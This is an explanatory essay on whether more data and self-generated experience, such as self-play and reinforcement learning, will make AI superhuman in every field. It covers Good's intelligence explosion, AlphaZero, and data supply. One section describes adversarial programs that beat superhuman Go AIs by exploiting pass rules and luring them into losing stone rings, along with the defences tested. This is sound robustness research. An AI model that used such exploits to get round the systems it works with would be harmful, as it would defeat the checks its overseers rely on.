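# Will training on more data and on self-generated experience make AI superhuman at everything?

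## The claim, its five steps and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform every human at some tasks, such as chess and Go, and many AI researchers expect the same to happen with every other kind of mental work. One argument for this is that machine-learning systems get their abilities from examples, and more good examples tend to make them better. People have written down a limited amount, but a system can also make its own examples by playing games against itself, attempting problems, or acting in the world and recording what happens. The claim is that systems that keep gaining access to data and increasingly train on experience they generate themselves will surpass human ability in every field.

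The claim combines a forecast about the supply of data, a theory of how machines learn, and a theory about what happens once machines help build their successors. Someone can accept one of these and doubt the rest.

### Superhuman and general

"Superhuman" describes how well a system does a task, and "general" describes how many tasks it can do. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division but can do almost nothing else. Most adults can do a very wide range of tasks but are not the best in the world at any of them.

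A popular scale from Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rates how well a system performs separately from whether its abilities are narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a "competent" system as performing at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a superhuman system does better than all humans. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses the scale to rate AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as superhuman at Go but below competent at everything else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo as a virtuoso instead, but they also class it as narrow.

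Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argued that two labels for breadth may be too few and proposed five levels of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales. A system at the top level can carry out the whole range of human cognitive tasks, but it need not do them better than people and could be mediocre at all of them.

Researchers also disagree about how capable a general system must be to count as superhuman. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The claim requires less than ASI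 in this sense. Superhuman general ability here means performance above the best human experts in essentially every cognitive field.

Impressive results in many separate fields therefore don't settle whether AI will become superhuman at everything. Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that matches the median human in every area to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

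### How a model gets its abilities

Most of the leading systems begin as large language models. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly written by people. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make "Paris" more likely. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The average penalty on text the model has not seen is its *pretraining loss*, also known as log-perplexity, and lower is better. It measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, whether or not what they wrote is true.

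A *base model* is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text, so it is awkward to use as an assistant. If it is given a quiz question, it may produce another question instead of the answer, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Suppose a developer has a model write sixteen solutions to 17 × 24, and five reach the correct answer, 408. Training then makes the model more likely to use the kind of working in those five and less likely to use the kind in the other eleven. The solutions have to be scored, but nobody has to write a correct one for the model to imitate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics, and with the jump in ability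 that many users noticed in early 2025.

The score comes from a *verifier*, a procedure outside the model that decides whether an output is right. For the multiplication, the verifier compares the answer with 408. For a computer program, it runs a suite of tests, and for a game of chess, it applies the rules to determine who won. For mathematics, it can be a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Checking often takes far less work than solving, so a verifier can be much simpler than the system it scores. But no such procedure exists for judging a eulogy or a foreign policy.

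*Synthetic data* is training data written by a model instead of a person, such as ten thousand algebra exercises with worked answers that a large model writes for a smaller one. *Self-training* is any training on data that the system itself produced, whether games, answers, tasks or text. The sixteen attempts at 17 × 24 are a small example. *Self-play* is self-training in which a system competes with copies of itself or sets problems for them. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program learns by self-play when it plays both sides a thousand times and adjusts itself after each result.

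Developers now combine all of this. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year the stages after pretraining, often reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more. So companies already train AI on self-generated experience, as the claim describes, but this doesn't show how capable that training will make it.

### Good, Sutskever, and Silver and Sutton

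I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, made the oldest version of the argument in 1965, without mentioning data. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, he wrote, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The writer Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

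Researchers now call the process *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve their successors, so that each generation speeds up the next. Good's reasoning starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, including machine design, and explains what would happen afterwards. Good offered a guess about how to build that first machine. In the abstract of the article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good predicted that it would "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry" and that designing it would take a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

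On 12 June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supplied a mechanism for the missing part in an email that described self-play as a key path to AGI. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, one of its recipients. Sutskever argued that when agents compete in an environment, each always faces a challenge of exactly the right difficulty, because its opponents are about as clever as it is. He compared this to a group of children, who challenge one another, and thought it would hold equally for a group of superintelligences. He wrote that the way to win is to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". In his view, self-play gives "something out of nothing" because the rules of a game can be simple while the best strategy is immensely complex.

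The "nothing" does include a set of rules and a verifier, meaning a way of telling who won. And getting better at a game is not obviously the same as getting more intelligent. In an email of 12 July 2017, Sutskever listed key ideas that the field still lacked, beginning with how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another, such as going from counting to multiplying to word problems. He expected researchers to find the right algorithm after two to four years of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation", once they had enough computing power. He also predicted that robotics would be completely solved within three years, which did not happen. He reported that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had beaten its best human tester in one-on-one play, but that opponents could still exploit it by "playing weirdly".

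*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published by David Silver and Richard Sutton in April 2025, is the fullest statement of the modern argument. Silver was a key developer of AlphaGo, and Sutton developed several of the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning. They divide the recent history of AI into three periods, which Crouse (2025) summarises in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaGo learned by trial and error in closed worlds with exact rules. The era of human data began with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and brought breadth, because human text touches on nearly everything. Silver and Sutton think AI systems lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves in this shift. They expect the era of experience to recover that ability and keep the breadth.

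They argue that human data caps ability. In their view, imitating people can make a system competent at a great many things but probably not superhuman across many important topics. They add that developers have used up most of the high-quality sources, or soon will, and that human data lacks new theorems and inventions because nobody has thought of them yet.

A less familiar part of the argument concerns how answers are scored. Developers often train models on the judgements of human raters, who say whether an answer seems good. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because the raters decide before anyone has seen what the answer leads to. A system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained on the expert opinion of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained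 on the opinion of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by experiment, and Silver and Sutton believe that machines will have to do the same.

A fixed recipe for synthetic data would not be enough, in their view, because a strong learner soon outgrows it. The data has to improve as the agent does. Silver and Sutton want four features in such an agent:

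- **Streams of experience.** Today's assistants mostly deal in short exchanges and carry little from one to the next. An experiential agent would go on learning for months or years. A health agent might follow someone's sleep and exercise over a long period and adapt its advice to the results.
- **Grounded actions and observations.** The agent would do more than exchange text with a user. It would run code, operate a computer, or control a telescope or a laboratory's robotic arm, and observe what follows.
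- **Grounded rewards.** The score would come from consequences in the world: a resting heart rate, an exam result, the measured strength of a material. People can still supply it. Someone who eats the cake and reports on the taste gives a grounded reward, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe gives a prejudgement.
- **Planning from experience.** The agent would build a model of the world that predicts what its actions will cause, correct that model when it turns out wrong, and plan with it. It need not reason in human language, which Silver and Sutton doubt is the most efficient medium for thought.

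One worry about grounded rewards is that an agent pursuing a single number, such as a heart rate, will not do what its user wants. Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level design in which a separate network picks and combines signals from the world to suit the user's stated goal, and feedback on the user's satisfaction corrects that network over time. They offer this as one possibility and report no test of it.

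Their conclusion is also narrower than the claim people often draw from it. They predict abilities beyond those of any human "in many domains", not all. They also point out that experiments in the physical world, such as drug trials, take time, which may put a "natural brake" on self-improvement.

### The five steps

Put these texts together and the argument needs five things to be true.

1. Developers can still find or make enough useful data.
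2. A model can learn from its own output without degrading.
3. What it learns goes beyond what human data gave it.
4. Gains in fields where a verifier can check the answers carry over to the rest of thinking.
5. Better AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to continue far past human level.

Good argued for step 5 and assumed the others. Sutskever's emails on self-play are mostly about steps 2 and 3. Silver and Sutton cover the first four, some more fully than others. The steps form a chain, so the claim fails if any one of them fails and nothing replaces it. Failure would look quite different from step to step.

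If useful data runs out, models will stay at roughly the level that existing text and experience can take them to. Genewein and colleagues call this the data wall. Algorithms that learn more from the same data could make up for the shortage. A failure at step 2 would make it worse, because a model's own output would no longer count as useful data. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that naive repetition, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own output, leads to a plateau or a decline. They also describe a way to avoid this, which is to use extra computing power to search for better outputs and train only on those.

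Without step 3, the result would be a machine that knows what humanity knows and works much faster. Genewein and colleagues discuss this possibility as the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis of their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. Silver and Sutton use nearly the same thought experiment, and both papers conclude that the machine must observe the world itself. Silver and Sutton treat this as a research programme. Genewein and colleagues also see it as a possible bottleneck, since progress might then go no faster than physical experiments allow. They add that if single systems did stall near human level, large groups of them might still get further together. The thesis *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) includes steps 2 and 3 in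 its definition of a self-improving system as one that generates its own training signal and keeps improving beyond what human-generated signals provide.

In theory, the first three steps can work together without new information from outside. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that a closed system can master any ability if three conditions hold. Its feedback must be informative and stay in line with what outside observers want, its experience must remain broad enough, and it must have enough computing power and memory. Schaul's hypothetical example is a program that reads and writes mathematics. It has a proof checker, a list of theorems and conjectures, and a second list, empty at first, for smaller results of its own. It earns one point for each new proof of a statement on the first list. Over time it learns to break hard theorems into pieces and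 collect reusable lemmas, and it eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproven when Schaul wrote.

Schaul remarks that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty over feedback, because the proof checker is always right. If step 4 fails, and skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to other fields, the result is a system with superhuman ability in mathematics and programming but ordinary judgement about everything else. Salvaggio doubts the carry-over, writing that stronger performance on checkable tasks does not imply progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need. Silver and Sutton propose using measurements such as heart rates, exam results and sales figures as scores. If that works, far more fields become checkable and less depends on carry-over.

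Step 5 concerns whether the research workforce can grow faster than its workload. Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they note that a company can multiply artificial researchers by 20 in hours or weeks by running more copies. If the workload grows faster, AI might still edge past human experts, but its progress would then slow and depend on human researchers and larger budgets. That progress could still be fast for a while. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms, and calculate that effective computing power grows roughly tenfold a year.

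*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts systems into three groups by how much people oversee their improvement. In the first group, a person reviews each change. In the second, systems generate their own improvement signal and people audit the results. The third consists of closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall into the second group. Good's intelligence explosion would need something much closer to a closed loop, and the survey finds very few closed loops.

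Each case below bears on one or two of the five steps. Public forecasts and surveys of researchers don't test any step directly, but they show how many experts accept all five.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go from self-play alone | Steps 2 and 3, where the rules of a game provide a perfect verifier |
| The supply of text and the results of pretraining in 2026 | Step 1 |
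| Models trained repeatedly on model-written text | Step 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a base model given reinforcement learning without human-written solutions | Step 3, for reasoning in language |
| Models that write their own training tasks | Steps 1 and 2, for problems as well as answers |
| AI mathematics | Step 3, at the edge of human knowledge |
| Tasks without checkable answers | Step 4 |
| Automated AI research | Step 5 |

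## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning from self-play alone

The best precedent for the argument is a pair of DeepMind programs from 2017 and 2018. AlphaGo Zero, described in October 2017, became superhuman at Go by playing only against itself, without training on human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in the same way.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Each tries to surround territory and can remove a group of the opponent's stones by enclosing it completely. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human experts' moves, starting from random play and the rules of the game.

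### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. They improve each other in a loop:

1. The network receives a position and outputs *p* and *v*. The list *p* gives a probability for each possible move. The number *v* estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead. It explores 1,600 continuations, one after another. It favours moves that have scored well so far, and also moves that *p* rates highly but that it has rarely tried. Each continuation stops at a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the result counts towards the average score of the moves that led there. Moves that attract more of the continuations get higher probabilities in a new list, *π*.
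3. The program picks a move according to *π*, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the winner. The result *z* is +1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others.
5. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to *π* and *v* moves closer to *z*. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Training minimises this quantity, where *θ* stands for the network's internal numbers:

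*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search gives them 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The middle term is then about 1.09. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.75, if the network's probabilities matched those of the search. If *v* is 0.2 and the player wins, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and raising *v* to 0.4 would cut it to 0.36. The last term is a small penalty on large internal numbers, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

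The middle term is nearly the same penalty as in pretraining, except that the network predicts the result of its own search instead of human text.

### Why the loop climbs

AlphaGo Zero improves because following *π* usually leads to stronger moves than following *p*. A network that only copied its own choices would not improve.

The network produces the list *p* from a single position. The search applies the same network to many later positions, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. Suppose the network favours capturing one stone, but the opponent can reply by capturing five. The network may miss this in the current position. Two moves later the five stones are off the board, and even a mediocre evaluation reflects the loss. The average score of the capture falls, and the search uses its remaining continuations on other moves. Training on *π* then teaches the network to avoid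 the capture before any search. The next search starts from a better *p* and can explore subtler problems.

Silver and colleagues measured how much the search adds using Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The finished network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves without searching and 5,185 when it searched. So even at the end of training, the search still gave the network a much stronger player to imitate.

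But the evaluations inside the search come from the same network, so if the network overrates some arrangement of stones, the search may overrate it too. The game's result *z* corrects such errors because it depends on the rules and not on the network's evaluations, but it does so only for positions that come up in the program's own games.

As another safeguard, AlphaGo Zero required a new version of the network to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network, and it still kept improving. That is good evidence for step 2, at least where the rules decide every game.

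### The results

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, first for three days and then for forty days with a larger network. Its first opponent was the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and its second was AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017 and beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, that May. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the main AlphaZero matches in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018).

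| Program | Training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days, 4.9 million games | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days, 29 million games | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% |
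| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | Won 61% |

The training times are a bit misleading because AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and only 16 to train the network on them. One chip would have needed about five years to play the chess games and 178 years to play the Go games. Self-play removed the need for human data, but generating the games that replaced it took a lot of computing power.

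AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, which are long chains of forced captures, late in its training, although human beginners learn them early.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. There does seem to be a limit to how well a program can play Go if it only imitates people.

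AlphaGo Zero shows that human games were unnecessary, but it is less clear that they hold a program back if self-play follows. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. Its rating was 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. So a program that used human data achieved most of the improvement from the Lee Sedol version to AlphaGo Zero. The network design probably explains much of that improvement, since two design changes each added about 600 points in a separate test.

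AlphaZero showed that the method also works for chess and shogi. A Go position can be rotated and reflected without changing the game, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training positions from each one. Chess lacks this symmetry, and its pieces can act across the whole board. AlphaZero did not use the symmetry, and it played all three games with the same algorithm and network design. It beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to be both general and strong.

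"General" here describes the algorithm, though. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that learned chess could not play Go.

### What the games supplied

The phrase "without human knowledge" needs some qualification. Silver and colleagues list what they did give AlphaGo Zero, most importantly a perfect knowledge of the rules. The rules define the legal moves and determine the score of a finished game, so they serve as an exact, automatic verifier. They also determine which position follows from each move, so the program can look ahead without guessing what a move will do. A company deciding whether to launch a product has no comparable rules for predicting and scoring the outcome.

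Fixed rules also make experience easy to generate. The program can play millions of games of Go in parallel without a laboratory, customers or patients, and its mistakes do no damage.

Self-play also provides an opponent at the right level, the advantage Sutskever stressed in 2017. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so *z* is −1 whatever the beginner does, and the beginner can learn very little from it.

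### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

In self-play, a system always faces an opponent at its own level, but that opponent also has the same weaknesses, so the system doesn't learn to avoid mistakes that neither side can exploit.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. They trained a second program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and could use KataGo's network to predict replies. Because an untrained adversary would have lost every game, the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo.

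The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked against KataGo without search, and the researchers blocked it with a simple rule about when to pass. They then trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

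This adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best human players. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary was bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

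KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: more practice from prepared positions, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving, and a different type of neural network. They trained new attackers against each defence. The win rates below are for attacks on rings of stones.

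| Program under attack | Continuations it searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with practice positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more practice positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

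The defences helped, but none of them fully removed the weakness. One new attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 continuations per move, and in only 4% when it searched 4,096. People can learn to avoid the trap after a short explanation.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. Their experiment with a different network suggests that the problem did not come from the original network design, and playing a single opponent that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration. This is an argument by elimination, and they don't rule out that some other design would fix the problem. Still, their explanation fits the theory. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real programs play a finite number of games and see a tiny part of what is possible.

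So a system can be superhuman on average and still lose to a bad player who knows one trick. This weakens step 3 less than it may seem, since KataGo still beats every professional who plays normal Go. The adversaries also learned from games they had generated themselves, so self-generated experience in general isn't to blame. Training against a varied population of opponents might find more of the weaknesses, but it would take more computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. Still, anyone who relies on a self-trained system outside a game has to worry about its worst decisions as well as its average ones.

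### From closed games to an open world

The two programs strongly support steps 2 and 3 for games with fixed rules. They trained only on their own output, improved instead of degrading, and found strategies that people had not. In mathematics, a proof checker can serve the same purpose as a game's rules, and DeepMind later built AlphaProof on this idea.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero provide very little evidence about the other steps. They could not run short of data (step 1), because the rules let them generate as many games as their computers could play, but most subjects have no such rules. AlphaZero did not have to transfer its skill from chess to shogi, let alone to tasks without a verifier (step 4). Neither program improved its own learning algorithm (step 5). People designed each new version, and getting better at Go did not make AlphaGo Zero better at designing Go programs.

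Silver is now betting that the precedent extends to superintelligence. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to get there through reinforcement learning without any pretraining on human text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposed a less pure approach, meant to keep the breadth that human data had brought. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital, sums up the company's plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." Although Sequoia invested in the company, Huang and Lin call the bet contrarian and its timeline uncertain. They also credit the removal of human data with lifting AlphaGo's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000, although AlphaGo Master had made most of that gain with human data.

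The company needs something to replace the rules of Go. Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it", but if that world is too simple, the agent may master it and learn little about the real one. Building a complex enough one looks hard if Sutton, Silver's co-author on the era of experience, is right. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world.

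Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and four of the six senior people it hired that September had worked with Silver at DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June, it had chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

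## The supply of training data and the pretraining curves of 2026

AlphaZero made its own training data, but a base model learns mostly from human-written text, which is limited. For several years, many researchers expected step 1 of the argument, the supply of useful data, to fail first.

### The projected end of public text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared the stock of text with the growth of training datasets. They expected language models to use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, and lower-quality text some time between 2030 and 2050.

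Villalobos and colleagues revised their estimate of the usable stock of text in 2024, after other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as hand-picked sources and that models can benefit from training on the same text several times. The new estimate was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Meta had just trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing roughly 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in about three and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues expected datasets to reach the size of the usable stock between 2026 and 2032.

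How much repetition helps was the subject of *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained about 400 models, the largest on 900 billion tokens, and varied how often each model saw the same text. Up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that the benefit faded, and they fitted a formula to the decline:

*D′* = *U* + *U* · *R\** · (1 − e^(−*R*/*R\**))

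Here *U* is the amount of unique text, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *R\** is a constant of about 15.4. *D′* is the amount of new text that would have been equally useful. With one trillion unique tokens, four passes are worth about 3.7 trillion new tokens, sixteen about 10.6 trillion, and forty about 15.2 trillion. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 trillion.

The earliest projected date has now arrived. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that recent open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. If datasets had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 each year since Llama 3, they would be above 80 trillion tokens. So open-weight developers have used text more slowly than the projection assumed, and have still kept improving their models. The leading closed companies don't publish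 the size of their datasets.

Held works on Marin, an open project that builds language models in public, and describes what a team can gather without secret sources. Marin collected 152 open datasets totaling 25.25 trillion tokens. Many of them draw on the same public web crawls, so the team removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates. It also removed documents that contained answers to standard tests. About 23 trillion tokens remained, enough to reach the lower end of the range Held gives for recent models without repeating any data.

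### How much better data has helped

The projections measure the number of tokens, but developers have also become much better at choosing which tokens to train on. Marin's team sorted its documents into 200 groups, one for each combination of 40 topics and five levels of quality. It then trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the groups and used their test scores to predict which mixture would work best for a large model. Held notes that some documents are worth repeating many times, and that some poor ones are still useful because models will be given plenty of messy text in use.

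Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much this kind of work has contributed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a public model recipe that represented the state of the art. A recipe covers everything except the text, including the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, and the settings. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, such as an old recipe with new data.

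Datasets and training recipes both changed a lot between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 there were datasets like UltraFineWeb, which starts from crawls of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. The recipes went from that of GPT-2 to that of OLMo-2, an open model.

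Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not use pretraining loss because a model tends to do well on text that resembles its own training data, so any fixed test text would have favoured some datasets over others. To reduce noise in the scores, they repeated training runs from different random starting points.

At the largest scale tested, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0. Better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Spread evenly over six years, those factors are about 1.5 a year for data and 1.24 a year for recipes. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, and new data also helped old recipes.

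This is good evidence that a fixed web can yield more and more useful training material. But the experiment was tiny by industry standards, and Patel and Han give several reasons why the result may not carry over to large models.

A small model has little room for what it learns, so the choice of training data matters a lot. A large model has more room and may do better with a bigger, dirtier dataset. Heavy filtering can even hurt it, because it leaves less text, which the developer then has to repeat dozens of times. Patel and Han also think their measure undervalues better recipes. Much of the research on model design aimed to let developers use more computing power by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and an experiment with a small, fixed amount of computing power misses most of that benefit.

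The most important caveat for step 1 is that Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. Filtering a fixed amount of text can improve training only so much. They write that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if model-written text can't expand the supply without hurting performance, though they have no active reason to expect this.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Two months later, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI released evidence from much larger models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), reports the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki thinks progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors of text, and that most other techniques serve to harness them. He wanted developers to adopt pretraining loss as a shared basis for safety standards, and thought this outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors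 where OpenAI stands.

The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase. OpenAI kept this text out of training and used it to test every model. The test is fairly clean because a model can't have memorised text it never saw, and private code is less likely than a public web page to appear in a web crawl.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of Pachocki's values. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026), in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*, gives the figure for the unreleased model. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

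| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| An unreleased OpenAI model | 0.732 | 48% |
| The range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

These small reductions in loss compound over a passage. For 100 tokens of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the actual text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does. The loss will never reach zero, because a programmer could nearly always have written something slightly different, but nobody knows exactly how low it can go.

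METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models over time (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). It left the unreleased model out of the fit. From 2022 until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in the trend in February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At the newer rate, OpenAI would lower the loss from 0.732 to 0.70 in two to three months, compared with about a year and a half at the older rate.

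The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects several reasons for caution about the curve itself in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). OpenAI admits that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if nobody corrected for the change, the curve may hide some progress around 2024. That would exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it would not explain the fall in 2026.

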